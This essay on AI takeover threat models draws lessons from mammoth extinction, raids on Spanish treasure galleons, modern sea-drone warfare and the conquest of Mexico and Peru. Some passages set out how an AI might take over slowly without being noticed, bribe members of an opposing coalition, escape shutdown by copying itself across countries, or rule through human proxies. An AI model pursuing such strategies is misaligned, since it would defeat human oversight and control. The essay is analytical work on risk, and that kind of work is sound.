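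Isotopes also can't show whether meat was hunted or scavenged. But a family relying on scavenging would have had to find many dead mammoths to get more than a third of its protein from them, probably for more than a year.

Byram, Lightfoot and Sunseri (2024), in *Clovis points and foreshafts under braced weapon compression*, suggest that some Clovis points were the tips of pikes used to kill such animals. A hunter braces the butt of a pike against the ground, and a charging animal impales itself. If the Clovis people hunted this way, the number of hunters would have mattered less. The researchers collected historical accounts of people who killed bears, boars, lions and jaguars with braced pikes, some of them alone.

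They also dropped weights onto pike tips fitted with replica points. Sharp points pierced wet cowhide at 4 to 8 joules. When the points hit an oak plank, which stood in for bone, the bindings gave way at 39 to 62 joules. In a more rigid mounting, the stone broke only at 82 joules or more. A hunter could have tied the point so that it pierced the hide and then, if it struck bone, slipped back unbroken while the wooden shaft kept going in.

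The force behind a pike comes from the animal's own movement. Byram and colleagues estimate that a person thrusting a spear delivers about 660 joules, a mammoth turning onto a pike about 2,000, and a charging giant bear about 16,000. The prey's size, its main advantage in an ordinary fight, makes the wound worse. If Clovis hunters did use pikes, their success depended more on a clever weapon and steady nerves than the standard picture of a coordinated band implies.

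But nobody has found a Clovis point still attached to its shaft, and the researchers found no detailed account of anyone using a braced pike against an elephant. Their tests used falling weights and a stationary target, so the results show that the design is feasible but not whether it would stop a moving mammoth.

Archaeologists also agree on few sites where people killed or butchered the large animals that later died out. *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* counts 15 to 26 such sites in North America, depending on how strictly one judges them. They involve only five of the 37 extinct genera (groups of related species), most often mammoth. This criticism of the hunting explanation comes largely from Donald Grayson and Meltzer, who look for direct evidence of contact, such as a stone point embedded in a bone or cut marks from butchering. For the other 32 genera,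 the record shows at most that they and people lived at the same time. Critics add that at about 90 sites from the same period, people killed or scavenged large animals that still exist, such as bison and elk.

The count is a minimum, however. An elephant's thick muscle and cartilage keep a butcher's blade away from the bone, and a review cited by Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues found cut marks, including merely possible ones, at only a third of 36 early European elephant sites. Wounded animals may also have died far from the hunters. New finds can still add to the evidence. For example, Waters, Newell and colleagues (2023), in *Late Pleistocene osseous projectile point from the Manis site, Washington*, report a mastodon hunt 13,900 years ago, several centuries before the first Clovis points.

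### From one kill to the loss of a species

Hunters who can kill an elephant cannot necessarily eliminate the species. To do that, they have to keep killing elephants faster than births replace them. The main layer at Neumark-Nord contains 36 elephants and took about 300 years to form, which comes to about one elephant every eight years. The true rate was higher, because mining destroyed some skeletons before anyone could record them. But the Neanderthals hunted there for more than 2,000 years without running out of elephants.

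Suppose a herd of 10,000 mammoths can grow by 3% a year, and hunters kill 5% a year. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year, so after t years it has

10,000 × 0.98ᵗ

members. It falls below 100 when 0.98ᵗ is less than 0.01, which happens after ln(0.01)/ln(0.98), or about 228 years. In the first year the hunters kill 500 animals, and the herd would otherwise have grown by 300. After ten years about 8,200 are left, and the hunters might hardly notice the difference. They never win a decisive fight, and the herd could recover at almost any point if they stopped.

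A small change in the rate of killing reverses the result. If hunters take 3% a year, the herd stays at 10,000, and if they take 2%, it grows. The herd's slow breeding is therefore at least as important as the hunters' skill. Rabbits, which can multiply several times in a year, would easily survive a 5% loss.

The hunters in this example are also not a tiny force. If each mammoth provided 2,500 daily rations, 500 kills would feed about 3,400 people for a year, or one person for every three mammoths. Mammoths were smaller than the elephants of Neumark-Nord, so the real figure would be lower, but a band of 25 could not have used nearly that much meat.

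The calculation assumes that hunters keep killing 5% of the herd even when mammoths are scarce and hard to find. People who ate only mammoth would have starved or moved away long before the herd fell to 100, giving the herd time to recover. People who could live on elk and bison could have kept killing mammoths whenever they came across them. The Montana woman's mixed diet fits this second pattern.

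### Hunting or climate

Scientists have argued for decades about whether hunters caused the late Quaternary extinctions, which affected large animals on several continents. The theory that they did is called overkill. North America lost 37 genera of large mammals towards the end of the last ice age, when people were spreading across the continent and the climate was changing quickly.

The strongest recent study supporting the climate explanation is *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021), by Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt. They estimated changes in human and large-animal populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, using a statistical method that allows for the uncertainty of each date. They reasoned that if hunters caused the extinctions, animal numbers should have fallen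 as human numbers rose. They found no such relationship, but did find that animal numbers followed changes in climate.

Critics replied that no accurate guide to population size exists for this period. The number of dated bones also depends on what survived and what researchers chose to date. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022), in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist*, stood by their result and pointed out that they had used the datasets from Broughton and Weitzel's *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018), which had linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. The two statistical methods led to such different conclusions from the same dates that neither result is strong evidence.

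A further problem, suggested by the slow-decline calculation, is that a steady human population could wipe out a species without producing the correlation that Stewart and colleagues looked for. The herd of 10,000 disappears even though the number of hunters never grows, because its survival depends on the share of the herd that they kill each year.

The most recent large study on hunting appeared in July 2026. According to McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026), Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues compared animal bones from 50 sites between Alaska and South America with the animals that probably lived nearby. They concluded that very large plant-eaters, though rare in the landscape, supplied 83% to 88% of the early hunters' food. Because large bones survive better than small ones, the team tested the result by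 artificially raising the counts of small animals, and it held.

The extinctions also moved south, as one would expect if people caused them. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals of Clovis times were gone from North America by 12,800 years ago, and giant ground sloths lasted in South America until about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major factor and that climate change made its effects worse. He and Chatters also led the Montana study, so the two papers are not independent support for the theory.

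Other evidence from South America suggests that people there hunted less. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* compares bones chewed by sabre-toothed cats with bones from nearby archaeological sites. The cats had fed on a wider range of large plant-eaters, while many of the human sites contained only bone fragments from one or two animals of a given kind, some of which had been burnt as fuel. People seem to have used these animals occasionally rather than hunted them systematically, though the finds come from a small area.

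Hunting and a worse climate may each have been harmless without the other. If hunters kill only 2% of the same herd each year and its normal growth is 3%, the herd still increases. If a worse climate reduces its growth to zero but nobody hunts it, its numbers stay level. With both, it shrinks by 2% a year and falls below 100 in the same 228 years. A combination of this kind seems the most likely explanation for the mammoth's extinction, since people clearly ate mammoths and mammoths bred slowly. For most of the other extinct genera, the case for hunting depends on timing alone.

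### Which side resembles the hunters

Even if hunters did exterminate the mammoth, mammoths lacked almost all the abilities that a human or AI opponent would have. They could defend themselves and perhaps their herd, but they had no strategy against hunters as a group. They couldn't copy the hunters' weapons or form alliances with other species. Potter notes that mammoths in the Americas would not have learned to be wary of human hunters either. The hunters had language, tools and knowledge built up over generations, so a band that found a better way to kill a mammoth could teach it to others.

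In the takeover argument, AI is the hunters and humanity is the mammoth, a large and powerful incumbent that has never faced an opponent that plans better than it does. Intelligence was the hunters' decisive advantage, and the argument's proponents expect AI to have the same advantage over people. The mammoths' slow decline suggests that an AI side could also displace humanity over many years without ever winning a war, a possibility missing from stories of conquest.

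Mammoths, however, could not know that their species was declining. People keep records and could notice a loss of 2% a year long before it became fatal. They could also respond with AI systems of their own, whereas mammoths could not copy the hunters' weapons. A slow takeover would probably succeed only if people did not recognise it, or if it brought them enough benefits along the way that they did not want to stop it.

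In the coalition argument, the hunters represent people and weaker AI systems, and the mammoth represents the strongest AI. This version fits the numbers better, since many individuals surround one opponent. Humans would also start with some control over the ground, as the Neanderthals did at their lakes, because they own the buildings and power supplies that the AI needs. But the analogy fails on intelligence, because the hunters could outthink the mammoth, while the AI might outthink the coalition. Unlike a mammoth, the AI could also offer some members of the coalition a share of the gains to leave.

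The first comparison is therefore closer, although it exaggerates how helpless humanity would be. Wearing an opponent down also works much less well against an AI than against a mammoth. A mammoth herd took decades to replace heavy losses, but a program that can copy itself may replace them in minutes if it has enough computers. In this it is more like the rabbit, so a coalition would do better to take away the computers than to track down the copies.

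## Raiders, galleons and later small warships

Naval records only partly support another familiar story of the weak beating the strong, in which English and Dutch raiders in small, quick ships defeat the great galleons of Spain. The raiders took some very rich prizes, but nearly all Spanish treasure ships escaped them, and in most of the famous victories the attackers had more ships or guns than the Spaniards. Torpedoes and drones have since given small craft a much better chance of sinking a large warship, but not of taking over what its navy controls.

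### The Armada of 1588

In 1588 King Philip II of Spain sent the Armada, a fleet of 137 ships, to escort an invading army from Flanders to England. The English fleet was larger, with 197 ships, although popular accounts describe a few small English ships defeating the Armada. The English had 34 warships and the Spanish had 24. Most of the other English ships were armed merchant ships, and only 30 of those were over 200 tons.

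The English also fought in galleons, including their flagship, the 555-ton *Ark Royal*. The Spanish rated their galleon *San Salvador* at 958 tons, but the English captured it and assessed it at 600. The two countries evidently measured ships differently, so comparing their official tonnages exaggerates the Spanish advantage in size.

The Armada carried 2,431 guns, or about 18 per ship. English warships had more guns for their size. The *Foresight*, an English galleon of 294 tons, had 28, while the *San Esteban*, a Spanish ship of 736 tons, had 26. The *Foresight* also lacked the high wooden castles at bow and stern that made older galleons slow and clumsy. The Spaniards hoped to win by boarding, and about two-thirds of their men were soldiers. The English stayed out of reach and used their guns.

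Gunfire sank few ships, however. The Spaniards lost two large ships in the Channel, the *San Salvador* after its gunpowder exploded and the *Rosario* after it collided with other Spanish ships. They lost another five in the main battle, off Gravelines. They lost about 44 ships in all, so the fighting accounts for at most 16% of the losses. Storms and rocks destroyed most of the others on the voyage home around Scotland and Ireland, and the Spaniards scuttled some.

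The battle contributed to the Spanish losses in bad weather, because it had left many ships in a poor state to survive it. English fireships had forced Spanish captains to cut their anchor cables at Calais, and a ship without good anchors could not hold itself off the Irish coast. The English suffered much more from disease than from the enemy, losing 2,000 to 3,000 men to illness and 50 to 100 at Gravelines.

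A year later, Queen Elizabeth I sent more than 180 ships and about 27,000 men against Spain and Portugal to destroy what remained of the Armada, start a revolt in Lisbon and seize a base in the Azores. A garrison of about 1,500 held out at Coruña, and the expedition achieved none of its aims. In both years the larger invading force failed far from home, which suggests that supply and distance mattered at least as much as ship design.

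### How often raiders took a Manila galleon

From 1565 to 1815 the Manila galleons carried silk, spices and porcelain from the Philippines to Acapulco, Mexico, and returned with silver. One capture could make a crew rich. But World History Encyclopedia's *Manila Galleon* counts only four captures at sea in those 250 years, and attributes the low number to the galleons' heavy armament.

Raiders captured a galleon on about one voyage in 200, or 0.5%, based on the 788 crossings listed in *Shipwrecked by Rents* (Arteaga, Desierto and Koyama, 2020). *Maritime Disasters in Spanish Philippines* (Isorena, 2015) found only 400 recorded voyages, which would double the rate to 1%. A broader count, which includes ships that enemies sank or captured in wartime, has 26 losses among 108 ships. That is nearly a quarter of the ships, but each made several voyages, so the losses amount to only 3.3% of the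 788 crossings.

Storms and bad management did far more damage than raiders did. Arteaga and colleagues list 99 voyages that ended in shipwreck or a return to port, about 25 for every capture. Isorena lists 59 disasters and attributes them mainly to storms, rocks, pilots' errors and overloading. Isorena mentions a Dutch threat in only two cases. In a third, the *Santa Ana* burned after an English raider captured it.

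Spain lost many more galleons to corruption than to raiders. Merchants in Manila bribed officials for cargo space, and the officials overloaded the ships and let them leave after the safe season had ended. Arteaga and colleagues found that leaving Manila late raised the chance of a failed voyage by 16 to 21 percentage points. The *San José*, which sank in 1694, carried more than 12,000 packages, three times the legal limit.

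Raiders who captured a galleon were seldom the weaker side. The exception is Thomas Cavendish, who took the 600-ton *Santa Ana* in 1587 with two small ships, but the galleon had no cannon because the Spaniards did not yet expect enemies in the Pacific. In 1743 George Anson captured the *Covadonga* with a 60-gun British warship. In 1762 another 60-gun ship and a frigate took the *Santísima Trinidad*, one of the largest galleons ever built.

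Around the turn of the year 1709–10, the English privateer Woodes Rogers, a private captain whose government had licensed him to attack enemy ships, captured the *Encarnación*. His two main ships carried 66 guns between them, and the *Encarnación* had 20. On 4 January he attacked the larger *Begoña*. According to Guampedia's *Adventurer*, the battle left eight men dead and 28 wounded, and the galleon got away. In terms of Hughes's salvo model, the *Begoña* had too much staying power for Rogers's guns.

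Rogers then waited for the *Begoña* at Guam, but it never came. The ship was still making Pacific crossings in 1718, when it carried 105 priests to Manila, according to Guampedia's *La Nao de China*.

### The treasure fleets and their convoys

Spain protected its Atlantic trade from 1566 to 1790 with convoys, in which armed galleons escorted merchant ships carrying silver and other goods. Raiders could no longer attack merchant ships one at a time without facing the escort.

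A simple example shows why convoys worked. Suppose 20 merchant ships cross the ocean separately, and a raider has a 10% chance of finding each. On average, it finds and captures two. If the ships sail together, the raider has perhaps a 10% chance of finding the whole convoy, and may have time to seize two ships before the escort drives it off. It then captures an average of 0.2 ships, a tenth as many.

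But an enemy strong enough to defeat the escort could take all 20 ships. The average loss would then still be two ships, but it would come from a small chance of losing the whole convoy. Sailing together makes the ships' fates correlated, much as shared weaknesses do for copies of an AI program. From 1740 Spain also licensed ships to sail alone in the Pacific, and they were better able to avoid capture by the Royal Navy.

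Convoys were vulnerable to a strong enemy. In September 1628 Piet Hein, an admiral of the Dutch West India Company, used 31 ships to trap a treasure fleet of 21 in the Bay of Matanzas in Cuba. He captured 12 of them, apparently without losing a man. Hein had the larger fleet, though people often remember this as a raid by underdogs.

Nobody else captured as much of a treasure fleet as Hein did. English-led forces destroyed treasure ships at Tenerife in 1657 and Vigo in 1702, but the Spaniards had already landed most of the silver. English squadrons also took or sank parts of fleets in 1656 and 1708. If only one fleet had come home every two years, there would have been 112 in the system's 224 years. Hein's capture would then represent under 1% of the fleets, and all five attacks together under 5%.

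The chance of losing a ship on a voyage differs from the chance that an attack succeeds, because most voyages never met an attacker. These nine attacks or attempted interceptions give some idea of what happened when the two sides did meet:

| Year | Attackers | Spanish side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1587 | Cavendish, 2 small ships | *Santa Ana*, alone | Captured |
| 1606 | Dutch fleet, 14 to 24 ships | At least 20 ships | Dutch lost 3 ships |
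| 1628 | Hein, 31 ships | 21 ships | 12 ships captured |
| 1638 | Cornelis Jol, 17 galleons | 7 galleons, 14 smaller ships | Dutch withdrew |
| 1681 | Brandenburg squadron, 6 ships | 12 galleons, 3 fireships | Brandenburgers withdrew |
| 1709–10 | Rogers, 3 ships | *Encarnación*, alone | Captured |
| 1710 | Rogers, 3 ships | *Begoña*, alone | Attack failed |
| 1743 | Anson, one 60-gun ship | *Covadonga*, alone | Captured |
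| 1762 | 60-gun ship and frigate | *Santísima Trinidad*, alone | Captured |

Attackers won four of the five fights against lone galleons but only one of the four against fleets. The list has a selection effect, since it leaves out raiders who searched for months and found nothing, but it still fits the view that raiders did best against isolated ships.

### Why raiders won when they did

Raiders first had to find a galleon. According to *Galleons, 1577*, part of Bruce Cruikshank's list of voyages, Francis Drake captured two pilots who had sailed on Manila galleons in 1579, along with their charts and sailing directions. The galleons also sailed on a fairly regular timetable because of the winds, and usually approached America along the same stretch of the Californian coast. Cavendish and Rogers could therefore wait near the southern tip of Baja California instead of searching the Pacific.

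The target then had to be out of reach of help. A lone galleon in the Pacific might be weeks from the nearest friendly warship. Ships in a large group can also be isolated if they aren't ready to fight together. In 1627 Hein sailed three ships into a Brazilian harbour that held 34 Portuguese vessels, 16 of them armed, and captured at least 22. This raid is a much better example of a few ships beating many than his victory at Matanzas.

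Surprise helped a raider fight part of the enemy's force before the rest could respond, and speed let him decline battle or leave before help arrived. In 1681 a squadron from the German state of Brandenburg attacked a group of Spanish warships that it had mistaken for a merchant convoy full of silver. The warships were looking for raiders. The Brandenburgers fought for two hours and escaped into a Portuguese port, and the real convoy reached Cádiz while they were repairing their ships.

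The freedom to choose fights can make a force look much stronger than it is. For example, a raider might meet three weak ships, each of which he would beat 90% of the time, and seven strong ships, each of which he would beat 10% of the time. If he fought all ten, he would win an average of 3.4 fights, or 34%. If he attacked only the weak ones, he would win 90% of his fights with the same ships and crew. A raider's record is therefore weak evidence of how he would do in a war where he could not run away.

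Finally, raiders depended on ports and usually on a state, so a small crew at sea could be part of a much larger organisation. They needed somewhere to repair their ships and sell what they had taken, and a government's commission distinguished a privateer from a pirate. A large chartered company paid for Hein's fleet. Rogers, far from home, got supplies at Guam by threatening to bombard Spanish villages if the governor refused to sell him any.

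### Torpedo boats and the destroyer

A galleon could survive a lot of cannon fire from a smaller ship. The self-propelled torpedo, which the engineer Robert Whitehead developed in the 1860s, let small craft break open a large ship's hull below the waterline. By the 1880s many naval officers feared that cheap, fast torpedo boats would make battleships obsolete. In France, a group called the Jeune École, or Young School, wanted to use large numbers of torpedo boats against Britain's stronger navy. Its leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886.

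Navies responded by fitting battleships with searchlights and quick-firing guns, and by hanging steel nets around them at anchor. They also built a new type of ship, the torpedo-boat destroyer, which was fast enough to catch torpedo boats, had guns heavy enough to sink them and could stay with the fleet in rough seas. Britain launched HMS *Havock*, one of the first, in 1893. The large navies soon armed their destroyers with torpedoes, the weapon that was supposed to defeat them, and destroyers took over much of the torpedo boat's work.

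The threat remained, however. In 1904 Japanese destroyers surprised the Russian fleet at Port Arthur and damaged three large ships, though they sank none. In 1918 an Italian motorboat torpedoed and sank the Austro-Hungarian battleship *Szent István*, which weighed about 20,000 tons. Battleships remained in service for decades, but they needed a constant screen of smaller ships, which made each one more expensive to use.

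### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, and it scuttled its flagship to prevent capture. Russia's Black Sea Fleet, based at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, blockaded Ukraine's ports. Ukraine responded with missiles and sea drones, which are small remote-controlled boats that carry explosives.

Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the Russian Black Sea Fleet's worst single loss, in April 2022. Sea drones attacked Sevastopol that October, and in February and March 2024 they sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. By then Ukraine claimed to have destroyed or disabled about a third of the fleet. Russia had already moved many of its ships east to Novorossiysk, on its own coast, and Ukraine had reopened a shipping route along the Black Sea's western shore.

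The drones deserve only part of the credit for this. Missiles supplied by Britain and France also made the port of Sevastopol unsafe, hitting the fleet's headquarters and a submarine in dry dock there in September 2023. Ukraine is a David only at sea. It has a large army, a long coastline to launch from, and powerful allies that supply weapons and intelligence.

The economics do favour drones. Ukrainian officials have estimated that a drone costs roughly $250,000 and a corvette roughly $60 million. At those prices, 240 drones cost as much as one corvette. The drones carry no crew, so the operators survive a failed attack and can try again. Cavendish could not have continued his voyage after losing even a few ships.

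Russia put barriers across harbour entrances, added guns to its ships and sent helicopters and aircraft to hunt the sea drones. Ukraine then armed some drones with anti-aircraft missiles and used them to shoot down helicopters at the end of 2024. Russia also copied the drones, and in August 2025 one of its own hit a Ukrainian naval ship near the mouth of the Danube. The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Strikes Hit Novorossiysk Naval Harbor* (2026) describes how merchant ships have adapted too, with netting, cables and dazzle paint, a pattern from the First World War that makes it harder to judge a ship's course.

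By 2026 Novorossiysk was no longer safe either. On 12 August Ukraine attacked it with jet-powered drones, missiles and sea drones, and hit two frigates, a missile ship and a patrol vessel. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Confirms Hits on Four Russian Warships at Novorossiysk* (2026) reports that satellite images showed none of them on fire or sinking. Ukraine had claimed hits on the same two frigates in March, so hitting a warship in port does not always put it out of action for long.

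*Defence Forces strike four Russian warships in Novorossiysk*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, lists the security service, military intelligence, the border guard and the navy among the organisations that took part in the August attack. The operation was large and coordinated, though many of the weapons were small. The security service called it a step towards stripping Russia of all control over the Black Sea.

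Russia's fleet could still fight in November. BlackSeaNews' *Росія вперше за пів року вивела свої кораблі в Чорне море* reported that, according to a Ukrainian navy spokesman, Russian ships had put to sea for the first time in six months and Russia had made more than 20 launches overnight. Six months in port is a severe restriction on a navy, but ships with long-range missiles can do a lot of damage on one short trip.

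Ukraine has extended its attacks well beyond the Black Sea. *Five Russian Ships Hit in Just 12 Days*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes attacks from the Baltic to the Mediterranean on ships including a ferry and a missile corvette. Russia now has to protect ships in several seas at once, which is the problem the stronger player faces in a Blotto game with many battlefields.

### The Red Sea

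The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran supports, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. They controlled a long stretch of coast beside the route to the Suez Canal and used missiles, aerial drones and sea drones. By the end of 2024 they had attacked roughly 100 merchant ships and sunk two, and they sank two more in July 2025.

Most attacks failed, but many shipping companies avoided the risk by sending their vessels around southern Africa, which added about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. The number of ships using the Suez Canal fell by about half, to around 13,000 in 2024. Even if all 100 attacks had happened that year, there would have been fewer than one for every hundred ships that still used the canal.

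Spain kept sending galleons across the Pacific for 250 years at a similar risk of capture and a far higher risk of shipwreck. The voyages continued because Manila's merchants had no other legal route to Mexico and one successful voyage was immensely profitable. A modern shipping company could avoid the danger by taking a longer route, which requires some extra fuel and time. The longer route may even be cheaper, since a 1% war-risk insurance premium on a $100 million ship is $1 million for a single passage.

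The large navies did not lose a warship to the Houthis, a better result than a 2012 simulation at the US Naval Postgraduate School might have suggested. The blog Isegoria describes the simulation through a passage from David Hambling's book *Swarm Troopers*. In 500 runs, when eight simple drones attacked a destroyer at once, about four got through. Better radar and weapons reduced this to 1.3, but ten drones would usually score at least one hit against even the best defences.

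The results probably differ because the Houthis rarely got so many drones close to one ship at once. When they launched 18 drones and three missiles in a single attack in January 2024, carrier aircraft and several American and British warships shot them down together. The destroyer in the simulation had to defend itself alone. Like the treasure fleets, the navies did much better when their ships protected one another.

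Protecting warships did not make the route safe enough for trade, and the Houthis kept much of the world's shipping away without defeating the US Navy. Naval interceptors can cost more than a million dollars each, while many of the drones they destroyed cost a few tens of thousands. American air strikes in the spring of 2025 ended with a truce that covered American ships, but the Houthis went on attacking others.

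### Raiding, denial and replacement

These campaigns had different aims. Raiding means taking or destroying something and getting away, as Rogers did with the *Encarnación*. Denial means making an area too dangerous or expensive for the incumbent to use, as Ukraine did around Sevastopol and the Houthis did in the Red Sea. Replacement means taking over the incumbent's position, which at sea includes holding ports, protecting trade and collecting taxes.

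A force can be very good at stopping others from using the sea without being able to take over their role there. The Houthis can threaten a container ship but cannot run the shipping routes between Asia and Europe. Ukraine can make it dangerous for Russian warships to leave port, but its own merchant ships cannot safely use Russia's side of the Black Sea. Neither side controls the sea when each can sink the other's ships but cannot protect its own.

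The Manila galleon trade lasted 250 years, although failures from other causes were about 25 times as common as captures by raiders. It ended when the Spanish parliament abolished it and Mexico was fighting for independence. Raids could in theory lead to an incumbent's replacement by ruining it, but this trade survived far more failures than raiders caused.

A raider who settles also loses the advantages that made him successful, because he now has buildings, harbours and merchant ships to defend, and his enemy can choose when to attack them. This happened to the Dutch on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, which their privateers used as a base. In 1633 Spain sent 24 warships and 31 transports against a garrison of about 140 men and took the island within a week. A small naval power can hold territory, as the Portuguese did in the ports they seized around the Indian Ocean, but it needs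 forts, garrisons and local allies as well as good ships.

In the takeover argument, successful cyberattacks or sabotage by an AI would therefore be evidence that it could raid. Repeatedly shutting down power stations might deny people the use of them, which could be catastrophic without giving the AI control of the world. To replace humanity, it would also have to keep its own power stations, factories and computers running while people tried to destroy them, much as a galleon's owner had to defend the ship against raiders.

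The coalition argument requires only that people and weaker AI systems be able to restrain the strongest AI, not take its place. They could do this by denying it electricity and computers. But the AI could move, as Russia's fleet did when Sevastopol became too dangerous. An AI program with copies in several countries could move much faster than a fleet, so the coalition would have to cut off every place it could run at about the same time.

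## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents for AI takeover

Unlike most raiders, the conquistadors replaced the powers they attacked. In about thirty years, small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions seized the Aztec and Inca empires and several of the most valuable ports on the Indian Ocean. These conquests are the best historical evidence for the AI takeover argument, because a few hundred newcomers came to rule millions of people. They are much weaker evidence that a small force can win by itself, because nearly all the soldiers who captured the Aztec capital came from other Mexican peoples. Similar expeditions also failed in North America, Chile and Morocco.

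### The view Kokotajlo opposes

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay against a view he had heard from other people who think about AI. They held that nobody can take over the world without having more power than the rest of the world combined. A new AI would probably start in a laboratory with very little money, so they thought it would need either godlike technology or a long period of growing much faster than everyone else. One version of this view, which he later called the China argument, holds that an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to take over the world, because China is already far more capable than any person and still cannot do it.

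*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* disputes this view of conquest. It describes a takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you, in which a conqueror has to make people believe that everyone else is about to accept him as ruler. He also has to beat rival claimants in battle, but not all at once, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle.

A band of 500 that doubles in size every time it wins would have 128,000 members after eight wins, roughly the size of the army that besieged the Aztec capital. But if its chance of winning each time is 90%, and one defeat destroys it, its chance of winning all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 70% each time, the chance is only 6%. Under Kokotajlo's model, a tiny force could succeed this way, but there is also reason to expect many failures.

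### Three conquests

In the spring of 1519 Hernán Cortés reached Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way inland he fought some of the local peoples and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, where Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him.

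Cortés was acting without permission, so the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left some men in the capital, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack near the coast and recruited the survivors. By the time he got back, the city was turning against the Spaniards, and in the summer of 1520 they fought their way out with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and the city fell that August.

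Francisco Pizarro used much the same plan in Peru. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* lists 168 soldiers, including 62 horsemen, with about a dozen primitive guns and four cannons. The Inca empire had 8 to 10 million people and was just coming out of a civil war. Pizarro arranged a meeting with the winner, Atahualpa, then ambushed his attendants and captured him. With the emperor as a hostage, the Spaniards could give orders to people who might otherwise have defeated them.

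The Spaniards later killed Atahualpa, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought one another and did not control the whole region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque served the king of Portugal. In 1506 he helped plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, so that Portugal could control the trade between Asia and Europe. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers and got more help from home than Cortés and Pizarro did. But his enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo credits him with completing the plan by 1513.

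Kokotajlo attributes all three conquests to technology combined with cunning, and doubts that technology alone was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks the conquistadors also knew whom to recruit, when they could get away with breaking a promise and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions. They learned this from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports along the African coast.

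He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly even if it:

1. has a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power;
2. has technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not much better;
3. knows very little about the world when it starts;
4. is divided against itself.

Better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers and producing propaganda might therefore be enough for an AI to take over, without swarms of tiny robots or irresistible powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo also suggests that the war might be among humans rather than between humans and machines. A group of people with AI advisers could defeat other people, and by the end the advisers could have become the real rulers, using loyal humans to put down the rest. The fourth lesson implies that several AI systems could take over while competing with one another,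 as the conquistadors did.

He presents all this as suggestive evidence, not proof. He is not a historian, and he wrote the first version after reading only encyclopedia articles.

### Whose war it was

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521. Including their allies, the attackers numbered 81,000 to 201,000, similar to the 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

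Even allowing for the Spaniards' better weapons, local soldiers made up most of the army's strength. The conquistadors claimed to have killed 20 or 25 enemies for every man they lost, which a 2007 HistoryNet article regards as an exaggeration. But even if each Spaniard was worth 20 local soldiers, the 1,000 Spaniards would have been worth 20,000 men in an army that had at least 80,000 others, or at most a fifth of its total strength.

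The most important allies were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose independent confederacy had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly six decades and was slowly losing. When Cortés entered their territory in 1519 with 300 Spaniards, they fought and almost destroyed his force. After a few days, 50 of his men were dead and most of the others were wounded. HistoryNet estimates that his porters could have carried enough ammunition for only 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcaltecs could have defeated him just by surrounding his camp until the food ran out.

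The Tlaxcaltecs stopped fighting the Spaniards partly because two of their rulers were competing for power, and the one who had opposed the war gained the upper hand. They had also noticed what Spanish weapons could do. Armies in Mexico fought in long lines, and because both sides had similar weapons, neither could easily break through. The larger army usually won by going around the end of the smaller one's line. Spanish guns and crossbows could open gaps in a line, but the Spaniards had too few men to exploit them without the Tlaxcaltecs' much larger army. HistoryNet calls the outcome "a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took credit".

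This is a reason to doubt Kokotajlo's thought experiment about the 500 local warriors. If those warriors had been Tlaxcaltecs, with a trained army behind them and a strong motive to use it, they might well have defeated the Aztecs using Spanish equipment, without any Spaniards.

Many historians now agree that the Spaniards' native allies were decisive. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without them. Restall's *Seven myths of the Spanish conquest* (2003) counts the story of a few exceptional men among its myths. The Publishers Weekly review of the book describes his view of the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

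Restall went further in a 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to a review on HistoryNet, he considers Cortés a mediocre captain who was very lucky and survived other people's war. The historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, in his review of the book, sees this as a challenge to every existing account of the conquest, because they all assume Cortés was in charge. Lakeman, by contrast, gives both Cortés and Pizarro much credit for their leadership.

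The written record makes this hard to settle. Conquistadors exaggerated their deeds because they wanted land and money from the Spanish crown. Kirkus Reviews notes that most of the story of Moctezuma's timid surrender comes from a single letter. The Tlaxcaltecs also had reason to edit the past, because they wanted a reward for loyalty. A history they presented to the Spanish king shows them giving Cortés turkeys at their first meeting. Carballo compares it with a map by the neighbouring Otomi people that shows Spanish horsemen cutting off heads.

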